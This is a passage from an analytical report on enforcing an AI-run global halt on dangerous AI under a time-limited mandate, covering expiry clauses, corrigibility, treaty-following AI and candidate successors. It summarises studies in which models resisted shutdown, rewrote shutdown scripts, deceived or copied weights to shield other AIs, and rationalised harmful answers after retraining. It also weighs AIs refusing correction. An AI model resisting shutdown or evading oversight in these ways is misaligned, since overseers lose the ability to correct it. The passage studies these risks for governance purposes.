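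The founders could use the same methods to enforce the end of the mandate. They could store the expiry date with the other rules, and an AI saved in the first year could judge in the eighth whether a proposed order would extend the mandate. It would have had no chance to get used to power in between. Eight years isn't long for an institution, so the holder of such a mandate would benefit more from staff who don't change their minds than from durability.

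However, an ending is harder to enforce than permanence. A permanent institution can keep using its power to defend its rules, but one that gives up its power on a set date can't stop the old holder from coming back afterwards. Either the recipient has to prevent this, or the founders have to leave behind a permanent AI guard whose only task is to keep the old holder out. A guard strong enough to do that would itself be a kind of permanent ruler.

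### The mandate as a law that the AI obeys

Lawyers have proposed a less drastic way to restrain the people who control an AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls on governments to verify that such agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them any government power. Some officials and soldiers would refuse an illegal order or report it. That restraint disappears when AI does their work, and law-following agents would replace it.

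It is hard for a holder to choose which law the AI should obey. Sabotaging data centers is a crime in most countries, so a law-following AI would probably refuse to begin an intervention that nobody had commissioned. If the holder is a state, it can change its own law. An AI that followed German law, for example, would have kept obeying Hitler after the Reichstag extended the Enabling Act. The AI therefore has to follow a text that the holder can't amend alone.

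In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi propose that states build their AI agents to refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the provisions its plan might violate and interpret them, consulting a tribunal's rulings if the text was unclear. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse if that exceeded a limit set by the treaty. If the treaty were the mandate for the halt, the agent would refuse an order to keep enforcing the halt for the old holder after the mandate expired.

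Under international law, interpreters must read a treaty in light of its object and purpose, and Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend stating the purpose clearly so that an AI doesn't exploit gaps in the wording. This could backfire in a mandate whose stated purpose is to protect humanity from dangerous AI, because staying past the deadline may appear to serve that purpose. The founders would have to state separately that the deadline is meant to take power away from the holder whether or not the danger has passed.

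Interpreters also have to consider how the parties have applied the treaty, so a holder could fabricate a record in which other governments had accepted its continued rule. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a pro-Russian network that has already published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots in the same way. They also describe tests in which leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. They suggest letting the AI rely only on authenticated records, which helps if somebody other than the holder keeps them.

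A holder can also divide a forbidden job among many agents. One updates a list of chip owners, another predicts which of them will expand, and a third schedules power cuts. Each may conclude that its part is legal, even if all of them can see that the overall result isn't. The mandate would have to require each agent to consider what its work contributes to.

The proposal leaves open when a state may withdraw from such a treaty. If a mandate's holder could withdraw on the last day, it could free its AI from the deadline. The treaty text should therefore apply to the AI whether or not the holder is still a party, and it should cover every later version. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that covering later versions is difficult, because a model would need a dangerous amount of authority to control how its successors are built. Outsiders would also need lasting evidence of compliance. Hernandez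 Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that without such evidence the approach could reward AI that only simulates lawfulness.

### Writing the mandate

Suppose a company begins to enforce the halt on 1 January 2030, and its AI obeys this sentence: "The company may direct enforcement until 1 January 2038, unless this mandate is renewed." Almost every part of that sentence needs more work, though it looks clear.

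The AI has to know the date to tell when the mandate ends, but the company controls its clocks. The founders could design the AI to follow the company's orders only while it has fresh evidence that the mandate is still running. Each day it could send a random number to nine observatories in different countries and require five of them to return it with the date and a digital signature. The company couldn't reuse old replies, because they would contain the wrong numbers. But anyone who blocked the replies could stop enforcement, so the AI might need a grace period of, say, thirty days. The company could use that period to overstay its mandate by a month. It might also tamper with the source of the random numbers, though an AI that monitors the whole world would see many other signs of the year.

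The mandate also has to define an extension, preferably by its effect, as *anything that leaves the company able to direct enforcement after the deadline, or to recover that ability, without the consent of people who are free to refuse*. A definition based on names or titles would be useless, because the company could rename the mandate or pass it to a subsidiary, much as American presidents have replaced one emergency with another. Under the definition by effect, a new mandate with the same content is an extension if the company still has the power, and a handover if somebody else does. The table applies this definition to some orders the AI might receive.

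| Order | Is it an extension? |
|---|---|
| Continue for 90 days under the company "to allow an orderly closure" | Yes, since the closure should have been finished by the deadline |
| Obey a new mandate that gives the company the same powers under another name | Yes |
| Obey an agency whose directors the company can dismiss | Yes |
| Obey an independent agency that has hired the company's engineers | No, if the agency can dismiss them and keep the halt running |
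| Help the company train a replacement AI in 2036 | Yes, if the company would control the replacement after 2038 |
| Let the company keep only the chip registry | It depends on whether the company could use the registry to regain the rest |

The last case shows that a broad definition forces the AI to predict what people could do with the things they keep. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that AI agents can follow much longer treaties than people usually write, so drafters could address likely tricks in advance. A tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases before they arise. But longer texts can contain more contradictions, and a state's AI may choose whichever defensible reading suits that state, as its human lawyers often do.

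If a council of states can renew the company's term by majority vote, the AI has to work out whether the company has threatened or bribed the delegates. An AI that could reject a vote because it thought the voters were afraid would have enormous political power. The founders can avoid most of this problem by making the company's term non-renewable and letting the council continue the halt under someone else. The company would then gain much less by threatening delegates, although it might still try to get a friendly successor chosen.

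The founders will also make mistakes that people need some way to correct, but any procedure for correcting the mandate could be used to extend it. The rules could therefore let a simple majority of the council shorten the company's term or narrow its powers, but let nobody lengthen the term. Goertzel's Nanny had no such protection. It had a duty to listen when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood its goals, and they could have argued for a longer mandate as easily as for a shorter one.

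The hardest case is one in which the danger is plainly still present on the last day of the mandate. Suppose a laboratory appears to be six weeks from completing an AI that nobody could control, and the recipient of the enforcing AI's powers isn't ready to take over. If the enforcing AI stops on schedule, the result may be a catastrophe, but making an exception gives every holder that wants to keep its mandate a reason to produce an emergency.

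Suppose the danger is acute at the deadline in one case out of ten, and the AI always recognizes it. Suppose also that half of all holders want to stay, and that half of their attempts to fake an emergency succeed. The AI will then see convincing evidence of an emergency in 32.5 percent of cases, 10 percent because the danger is real and 22.5 percent because it is faked. More than two-thirds of these alarms are false, but a 31 percent chance of catastrophe is still far too high to ignore.

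The AI should therefore be able to keep the halt going without keeping the holder in charge, so that the holder would gain nothing by faking an emergency. It could continue routine enforcement for up to 90 days, take no orders from the company, and offer control to a list of recipients the founders ranked in advance.

If no recipient on the list can take over within 90 days, the AI must either stop or carry on alone. Stopping could restart the race when no one is ready to enforce the halt, while carrying on would leave the AI governing the halt with no human oversight and no end date. Before the mandate begins, the founders have to decide which the AI should do. The most useful step they can take is to prepare several recipients, so that this situation is unlikely to arise.

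## Whether such an AI would hold to its expiry

An expiry clause constrains the holder only if the AI follows the clause when the holder orders otherwise. Developers mostly try to give AI systems a nearly opposite disposition, *corrigibility*, which means letting authorized overseers correct, retrain or shut down the AI. They have good reason to, because any AI may have faults that only its overseers notice.

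### The conflict with corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues described the idea in 2015. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarizes it, a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It also doesn't deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. If a company has an eight-year mandate to enforce the halt, this leads to a problem:

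1. A corrigible AI accepts changes to its goals and instructions from its authorized overseers.
2. During the mandate, the company is the authorized overseer.
3. The company can order a change that removes or postpones the expiry.
4. A corrigible AI will therefore accept that change.
5. An AI that holds to its expiry has to refuse the change, and so has to refuse some corrections from its authorized overseer.
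6. The expiry clause may itself be faulty, and the AI can't always distinguish a needed repair from an attempt to stay in power.
7. An AI that holds to its expiry will therefore sometimes refuse a needed repair.

Suppose engineers discover in the seventh year that the AI will hand control to an agency that no longer exists. They would have to change the clause, but a company that wanted to stay in control could falsely give the AI the same reason for changing it.

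Some researchers want AI to put corrigibility before everything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes corrigibility as a deliberately "amoral" target, so developers don't have to specify all of human morality. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) would make it the AI's only goal, but acknowledges that this needs careful governance to prevent misuse. Such an AI would help its overseers stay in power for as long as they liked.

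*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible AI, which defers to legitimate overseers, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. It concludes that building an AI that defers to legitimate authority and still refuses to be misused is an unsolved problem. The distinction would help against a thief who steals the passwords, but less against a company that orders an extension on the last day, while its authority is still legitimate.

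### Would the AI want to stay?

The AI's task could give it a reason to continue. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about agents that care about interfering with their off switch only because of its consequences. Given some further assumptions, such an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. An AI built to prevent dangerous AI would have that preference if it thought its successor would do the job worse.

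Thorstad replies that an AI that cares about people's wishes would treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing is dangerous, and would usually comply. This is reasonable for ordinary shutdowns but works badly for a mandate. On the mandate's last day, the people giving the AI orders may be asking it to continue, while the request to stop is in a text that other people wrote eight years earlier. An AI that follows people's current wishes would side with the company.

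Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simple agents in small grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that such agents give up the useful work they could do in a longer run. This is hardly a drawback for an AI with a mandate, since its founders want it to give up whatever it could achieve by staying. But an AI with no preference about how long it runs also has no reason to insist on the deadline when the company asks for more time.

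### Proposed escapes

**Refusing to act, but never resisting shutdown**, would avoid part of the conflict. After the deadline, the AI would decline to enforce the halt for the company but would let the company retrain it or turn it off. Engineers could then correct a mistaken refusal. They could also train away a justified one, so the expiry would hold only until somebody retrained the AI.

Even so, the AI's refusal would make it harder for the company to stay in power after its mandate expired. One executive could extend the mandate by giving an obedient AI a one-sentence instruction. If the AI refused, the executive might need forty engineers and several weeks to do the same, and any of those engineers could tell other governments what was happening.

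**Giving another body the power to correct the AI** would mean that the company was no longer its authorized overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use corrigibility to redirect an AI toward "limited private interests". It recommends care over who may update an AI, how they may do it and what they may change, and suggests oversight bodies as a possible safeguard. For example, the company could give the AI its daily orders, while only a council of states could change its goals. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit, because a corrigible AI accepts that others can narrow or revoke its mandate. The council could therefore narrow or revoke the AI's mandate against the company's wishes.

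This seems the most promising escape, but the council needs engineers who understand the changes it approves, and it has to control the weights in practice as well as on paper. The council would also respond to an accident more slowly than the company. If the AI started shutting down hospital computers by mistake, nobody should have to wait ten days for a vote, so the company could have the power to pause the AI but not to alter it.

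**Limiting refusal to one narrow matter** would leave the AI corrigible about everything except changes that lengthen the company's control. It would refuse a needed repair only if the repair concerned the expiry itself. But training doesn't change one disposition at a time. The company could retrain the AI to recognize hidden data centers better and, perhaps without meaning to, weaken the expiry clause. The AI could prevent this by refusing nearly all retraining, but then the refusal would no longer be narrow. A narrow refusal therefore also depends on somebody outside the company testing the clause after each change and having the power to reject the new version.

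### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest describe two foreclosure guarantees a country could give to convince its rivals that it won't destroy them. It could guarantee that its AI systems lack the capabilities needed to defeat a rival, or that they would refuse to use those capabilities even if their operators asked. The holder's AI needs much the same capabilities to enforce the halt, so the holder can't offer the first guarantee and would have to promise that the AI will refuse.

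Patell and Guest identify four difficulties with such guarantees, and all of them apply to the holder.

*Steering behavior.* Nobody knows how to make an AI refuse reliably, and users often get systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. The holder would have eight years to try this, and an AI that refused 99.9 percent of the time would have about a 63 percent chance of giving in at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

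*Verification.* Outsiders have to believe both that the AI systems they know about would refuse and that no others exist. Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the usual training that makes a model refuse, so inspectors would also need evidence that nobody had altered the model since they examined it. To rule out unknown systems, inspectors would have to look for secret data centers. An AI-enforced halt already requires that search, but the holder would probably conduct it.

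*Inventions that outlast the AI.* In its third year, the AI might design cheap surveillance drones and a way of disabling chips from a distance. The company could still use both in the ninth year, even if the AI refused to help by then. Patell and Guest worry that forbidding all such work would block much beneficial science. The loss should be smaller for an AI that only enforces a halt, because its founders could keep it out of general research and require the company to hand over the AI's inventions along with everything else.

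*Successor systems.* AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, so each one would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the guarantee. Suppose the company replaces its AI twice a year and the guarantee has a 95 percent chance of surviving each replacement. After eight years, or sixteen replacements, the chance that it is still in place is 44 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the guarantee would need a 99.3 percent chance of surviving each replacement. The company could keep one version of the AI for the whole mandate, but that version's job would become harder as other people's algorithms improved.

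A guarantee that passes from system to system also brings back the conflict with corrigibility. Patell and Guest point out that such a guarantee would deliberately suppress people's ability to change an AI's goals, and that someone could use the same technique to make malicious goals permanent.

They are more comfortable with a modest version, in which developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. This would be a useful signal even if the government could get around it fairly easily. Special chips might one day enforce limits on what an AI can do, but they may take several years to develop.

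### Retraining the AI or replacing it

Since a company can retrain or replace an AI that refuses to continue, the refusal will stop the company only if all of these are true:

- The company can't run or alter a complete copy of the weights without other people's consent, and has no hidden copy.
- No other AI that the company can obtain is able to do the job.
- The company can't train a new one before others notice and stop it.
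- The company's staff can't enforce the halt without AI.

A company in this position has already lost most of its power to whoever controls the chips and the weights, but the AI's refusal could still decide the outcome in a close case. Suppose others would need a total of two months to notice the company recovering its power and stop it. The company can build a replacement in one month and succeed if the AI helps, but if the AI refuses and the company needs four months, others can stop it. This assumes that the company has no second AI that will help.

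### What developers have published

The leading American developers already have written rules on whether their AI may help people take power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" for its AI, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage telling Claude not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The passage compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

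The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or replace it, and ranks this above everything else. Claude is therefore supposed to refuse to help with wrongdoing without resisting shutdown or replacement. If Anthropic ever became a holder and wanted to keep its power past the expiry, Claude should decline to help, but Anthropic could then replace it with a model that would. Much depends on the word "legitimate", since a holder that overstays will say that the danger justifies staying.

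Abiri, a law professor, points out that the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the American military wouldn't necessarily be trained on it. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but it relied on its contract, not the constitution. An AI that enforces a worldwide halt would surely be a specialized system too, so the constitution might not apply to it.

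OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for mass surveillance, undermining human autonomy or eroding participation in civic processes. It ranks instructions by authority, and users, outside developers and OpenAI's own system messages cannot override the highest, called "root" rules. But OpenAI writes the root rules, so it can publish a new version or quietly train a model on different rules.

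When two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible for a chatbot, but an AI enforcing a halt would end it by doing nothing.

OpenAI has also said that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be deciding moral questions for everyone on a very broad scale. This objection is weaker against an expiry clause, because the AI would mostly have to judge who is in control and what the date is, and other governments could help write the clause.

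### Do current models refuse to help?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 percent of requests to reduce somebody else's power, and 23.6 percent of requests to take power from others. For requests to take power from others, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when one person would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would.

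The models therefore treat taking power from a society as more serious, but they still helped more often than not. The requests didn't mention any illegal means, and some concerned fiction or office politics, which makes this result less alarming. The differences between models may matter more, because average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1 to 35 percent. A holder that expected to overstay could choose a model that rarely refuses.

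The odds that a model would refuse a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent, which is mildly encouraging if the holder of a mandate relays its orders through other AI systems. The odds of refusal were about 16 percent lower when the United States would lose power than when it would take power from another country. An enforcing AI with a similar bias might hold an American company to its deadline more strictly than a Chinese one.

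Martorell and colleagues sent each request as a single message and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A holder would give its AI thousands of connected tasks over several years, few of which would look like requests for power.

### Do current models accept shutdown?

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They gave each model a list of math problems and warned it partway through that continuing would trigger a script to shut it down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

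These models had no instruction to allow the shutdown, so they may just have been trying to finish their work. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Stronger wording brought Grok 4's rate down to 2 percent. Under some conditions, however, models interfered in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Surprisingly, they were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules such as an expiry clause.

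*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, offers ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation for the resistance than a desire to survive. The researchers report that the resistance vanished when they made clear that complying with the shutdown took priority over the task. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the math problems, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from a single model. If the DeepMind researchers are right, precise drafting would solve much of the problem, but the holder would be trying to make the instructions ambiguous again.

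Later tests are less reassuring. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the Chinese model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 percent of the relevant cases without external guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. The higher figure is the one that matters here, because a holder that runs its own AI can remove the guardrails. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognized the shutdown tests as tests, so its behavior elsewhere could be better or worse. A month before this assessment, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

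An enforcing AI would probably run as many copies, and for it to expire, each copy would have to let the others be shut down. Fortune (2026) describes a Berkeley and Santa Cruz study that gave seven models a task that would lead to another AI's shutdown. All seven acted to preserve the other AI, and the researchers describe models using deception, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying weights. A second Fortune article (2026) reports that Google DeepMind found almost no sabotage by models to preserve *themselves* once the prompts stopped stressing how important their goals were. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz prompts had no such language, according to one of the researchers. An AI that enforces a halt will have instructions stressing that its goal is extremely important, so the conditions that made sabotage rare may not hold for it.

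### Do trained rules survive more training?

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested the effect of training a model against its own rules. They taught a small open model a constitution with five rules, including honesty and avoiding harm, and then rewarded it for answering certain harmful requests. Halfway through this second stage, it gave harmful answers 60 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the same model without the constitution. By the end, the two rates were nearly equal. When the researchers also kept rewarding the model for following the constitution in other conversations, its rate of harmful answers still reached 65 percent.

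The model also learned to argue that its rules didn't cover a request. It did this before 92 percent of its harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the model without the constitution. An enforcing AI that the company had retrained might likewise conclude that three more months "to allow an orderly closure" were not an extension, and inspectors who read its reasoning would find a plausible legal argument.

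Two other results are discouraging for anyone drafting a mandate. Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference to how well they lasted. A version of the constitution without the rule against harm also slowed the training about as much as the full one did, so the delay didn't come from the rule the researchers were attacking. Founders who add an expiry clause therefore can't assume that the clause itself will make the AI harder to retrain.

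Some of the training did survive, since the model's lying barely increased and it still cheated less on tasks unlike the ones that had rewarded cheating. Results also differ among the earlier studies that Khursheed and colleagues review. In one, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly when developers went on to improve a model's capabilities. In another, a small share of conflicting examples erased what the model had learned. Rules may last longer when later training has some other purpose, but a holder that wants to stay in power would aim that training at the expiry clause.

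Developers might make the clause more durable by teaching it earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short reflections based on a constitution to about a tenth of the documents a model first learned language from. Models trained on these reflections from the beginning followed the constitution better than models trained on them only near the end. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the advantage was about 4 percentage points in a smaller model and 19 in a larger one. But adding the reflections only near the end worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

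These models were small by current standards. If the result holds for much larger ones, other governments would have to agree on the clause before the company starts training the AI, and mistakes in the clause would be harder to fix afterwards.

### An eight-year mandate

All these experiments are much shorter than a mandate, and a far more capable AI might behave better or worse than the models in them. It should understand its instructions better, which would remove the ambiguity that seems to explain some of the resistance to shutdown. It would also be better at finding arguments that the sunset clause doesn't apply, and at recognizing when it is being tested. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* treats it as an open question whether a system capable of resisting correction can be made to accept it.

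The shutdown tests also differ from the end of a mandate because, in the tests, a person wants the AI to stop while an unfinished task gives it a reason to continue. When a mandate ends, the task may still give it a reason to continue, and the person giving orders may want it to continue too.

Founders could get closer evidence from rehearsals. Once a year, the AI would take orders from the council instead of the company for a week. This would test the clocks, the keys and the council's staff on the real system, and if the company began making excuses to postpone the week, other governments would have an early warning. But eight successes in a row would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 31 percent. The AI and the company would also know each time that the company would get its power back after a week, so they might behave differently in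 a permanent handover.

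## Choosing who receives the power

An AI that gave up power on schedule would still need to know whose orders to follow afterward. Power could go back to the people who had it before the intervention (a *return*) or to someone new (a *transfer*).

The holder can return some of its powers. If it seized data centers in Brazil, it can give them back to their owners and let Brazil's government regulate them again. But it can't return the power to stop AI development worldwide, because nobody had that power before. Each government could ban dangerous AI only on its own territory. The holder can abolish the worldwide power or pass it on.

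Abolishing the power to enforce the halt could restart the race to build AI. Some of the governments that regained their freedom would have been racing before the intervention, and they would now know what happens to countries that come second. Abolition therefore makes sense only if researchers have removed the danger, or if every government able to build dangerous AI has come to want the halt. Otherwise, someone new has to take over enforcement.

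### Four criteria

*Legitimacy* is whether the people living under the halt have good reason to accept the recipient's authority. As with emergency rulers, this depends heavily on who appoints the recipient and who can remove it. The recipient also needs the *ability to keep the halt in force*, which takes inspectors, engineers, money and probably the holder's AI. *Resistance to capture* is how hard it would be for one person, company or government to take over the recipient. *Independence from the holder* needs a separate test, because the holder could control the recipient from the start even if no one else could take it over.

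These criteria pull against each other. A body that includes everyone will usually act slowly, and one that can act quickly is worth more to anybody who captures it. The main candidates compare roughly like this:

| Candidate | Legitimacy | Ability to keep the halt in force | Resistance to capture | Independence from the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing states separately | High at home in democracies | Low | High | Varies by state |
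| United Nations | Fairly high | Low unless five governments agree | Medium | Low if the holder has a veto |
| Coalition of democracies | Low outside the coalition | High | Medium | Low if the holder leads it |
| New constituent body | Potentially the highest | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on who convenes it |
| AI acting on humanity's wishes | Disputed | High if it works | High if it works | Low, since the holder would build it |

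### Existing states and the United Nations

States already have police, courts and taxes, and many have citizens who accept their authority. Nobody could capture all of them by taking over one office. But the halt fails if any one of them fails to enforce it. Suppose twenty countries have enough chips to build a dangerous AI, and each has a 99 percent chance of enforcing its ban in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed for ten years is about 13 percent.

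Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three things that could in principle stop competition from pushing the world into a future almost nobody would choose: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defenders. States acting separately have neither of the first two. The third would help if people could easily defend themselves against a dangerous AI built elsewhere, but then they might not need the halt. A treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would supply coordination, but the treaty's council would then be the real recipient of the power.

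Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, and the decisions of its Security Council bind all members. Public support for world institutions is also greater than politicians tend to assume. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. With countries weighted equally, a majority rejected a world government when the question gave no details. Clear majorities favored one that was democratic, or limited to global issues such as climate change, except in the United States, where no version won a majority. The survey didn't cover an AI halt, and people can approve of an idea without accepting the sacrifices it would require. But the findings suggest that a recipient with a narrow task and some form of election would gain public support more easily than one with general powers.

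The main obstacle is the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Any of them could protect its own laboratories if each act of enforcement needed the Council's approval, or prolong the halt forever if ending it required a Council vote. A permanent member that held the power could also block the appointment of anyone likely to resist it.

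In *Research note on the UN Charter*, Van der Merwe and Hadshar think some such veto was close to inevitable, because the American Congress insisted on one and the Soviet Union would then need the same. Many founding members expected it to be temporary. According to the Stimson Center's *UN Charter Day Discussion*, they saw it as a ten-year trial, and drafted an article of the Charter in the expectation that a conference in 1955 would abandon the veto. The members have never held that conference, and even if they did, the five permanent members could veto any amendment. A holder's temporary privileges could likewise outlast their intended term if the holder had to consent to losing them.

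Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, has published a proposal for a second UN Charter that would get around the veto. Willing states would go ahead, and reluctant powers might join later. That could work for many of the UN's tasks, but if the reluctant powers hold the AI chips, a halt needs them from the start.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) doubts that a UN-run project to *build* AGI would suit the people whose support it would need, and notes that international organizations are often slow. Slowness matters less for routine inspections, which the IAEA has done for decades. The UN therefore seems better suited to supplying inspectors than to commanding the AI.

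### A coalition of democracies

The main alternative to a universal body is a coalition like MacAskill's proposed interim AGI project, in which the United States would hold a majority of the votes. MacAskill and Hadshar defend this kind of coalition in their Forethought note on world government, though they stress that their conclusions are tentative and cover only the scenario in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government.

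The first argument for a coalition in which the United States keeps 52 percent of the votes is that it is feasible. A global democracy would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. If other countries insisted on one, the United States might go ahead alone, and the result could be close to autocracy. This is a reasonable argument for countries negotiating before anyone has AGI. It is a weaker guide to handing over power after a halt, since the coalition is feasible largely because so little power changes hands.

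They also argue that global democracy might raise the risk of authoritarianism. They report that 64 percent of people across 24 surveyed countries approved of having a strong leader or the army run their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. The survey appears to be the one in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), where the median country's figure is also 31 percent, with a range from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. The 64 percent is presumably weighted by population, which gives India by far the most influence.

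Weighting by population is right for a world in which everyone has one vote, so the worry is fair. But people were answering about their own countries, and someone who approves of a strong leader at home may not want one for the world. When Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, Greece, Israel and Spain were the only surveyed countries where at least 1 percent of people suggested replacing it.

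A footnote in the forum version of MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026) gives a simple model of why a coalition is safer than one country. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to be an autocrat. If four leaders would have to conspire to take over the project, the chance that all four want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

This assumes that democracies go wrong independently of one another. Suppose instead that one time in ten, a wave of authoritarian politics raises each leader's chance of wanting to take over to 60 percent. The chance that all four want to is then about 1.4 percent, nine times as high. Such waves do happen. V-Dem, a research institute that scores countries on how democratic they are, estimates in its *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) that 41 percent of the world's people lived in countries becoming more autocratic in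 2025, up from 9 percent in 2005.

The voting weights matter even more. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could make ordinary decisions by itself, so only one leader would have to go wrong for those decisions to go wrong. V-Dem reports that the American score for liberal democracy fell by 24 percent within a single year, moving the country from 20th to 51st out of 179. Its elections remained stable, and another institute might score the change differently. Even so, a coalition that looked safe when its members signed the treaty could look much less safe by the time it received the power.

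Most people would also have no vote, because the nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but suggests it may be the best feasible option if the project needs the United States and the United States wouldn't accept less influence. MacAskill adds that he has become more hesitant about the whole project since he first wrote the proposal.

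MacAskill and Hadshar also reply that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, whereas going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. They may be right about diversity, but their argument doesn't give the other 91 percent, who would also live under the halt, a reason to obey.

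Admitting more democracies wouldn't solve this. V-Dem, which classifies India as an autocracy, estimates that 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders. A coalition therefore has to leave most people out or let governments they didn't freely choose speak for them. It could reduce the damage by only enforcing the halt and letting a wider body decide when it ends.

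### MacAskill's global convention

A new constituent body, one that meets to found an institution, could in principle represent everyone. MacAskill describes something like this in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (Forethought, January 2026). He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI speeds up technological progress about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

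The plan starts with a threshold. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had crossed it, using technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic indicators as guidelines. The threshold should come early enough that AI isn't yet seriously dangerous and no country is far more powerful than the rest, so that threats to withhold equipment, steal the AI or even use nuclear weapons can still be effective. It should also come late enough that politicians can see what is happening and AI can help the delegates think.

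The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month after the panel's decision, and would hold the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. MacAskill considers the United States, China and some European countries the most important participants. He expects the United States would still be "calling the shots", because he thinks a more equal arrangement would be much harder to achieve.

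The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation today. They would decide whether to restrict further AI development, how much to invest in safety, and whether many actors or only a few should be allowed to have superintelligence. They would also consider new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once AI can replace soldiers and police. If a month wasn't enough, they could extend the convention.

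MacAskill offers several reasons for the United States to agree. A pause would make other countries less likely to attack or steal American AI, and the country would keep its lead if that lead is comfortably more than a month. AI researchers could add pressure by agreeing to stop work unless the government kept its promise. He accepts that the plan fails if AI improves dramatically within days or if the leader is barely ahead. A commenter objected that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion that never comes.

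One month is a very short time to found an institution. The San Francisco conference that produced the UN Charter lasted two months, and according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, most of the work was done before it opened. An American planning committee had met 45 times over nine months and produced a first draft in 1943. MacAskill expects similar preparation before his convention. Whoever prepares the draft would have more influence than most of the delegates.

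He also considers the objection that the treaties would have no force because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the country might honor them anyway, and that the delegates could build in enforcement, for example by requiring all further AI development to go through an international project. The second reply is much better, provided other countries get real control over that project during the month.

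MacAskill designed the convention to govern rapid AI progress, but it could also choose who will take over a halt. It would have to meet before the intervention, because afterwards the threats that gave other countries some influence would no longer work, and the delegates could meet only with the holder's permission.

The holder of the power doesn't have to convene the body that chooses who receives it. *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI"*, a campaigner's proposal from 2024, suggests that a few diverse states call a constituent assembly for AI. It is modelled on the 1786 meeting at Annapolis, where a handful of American states began the process that led to the US Constitution. Such an assembly would be more independent of the holder, but it would have no power until states with chips decided to join.

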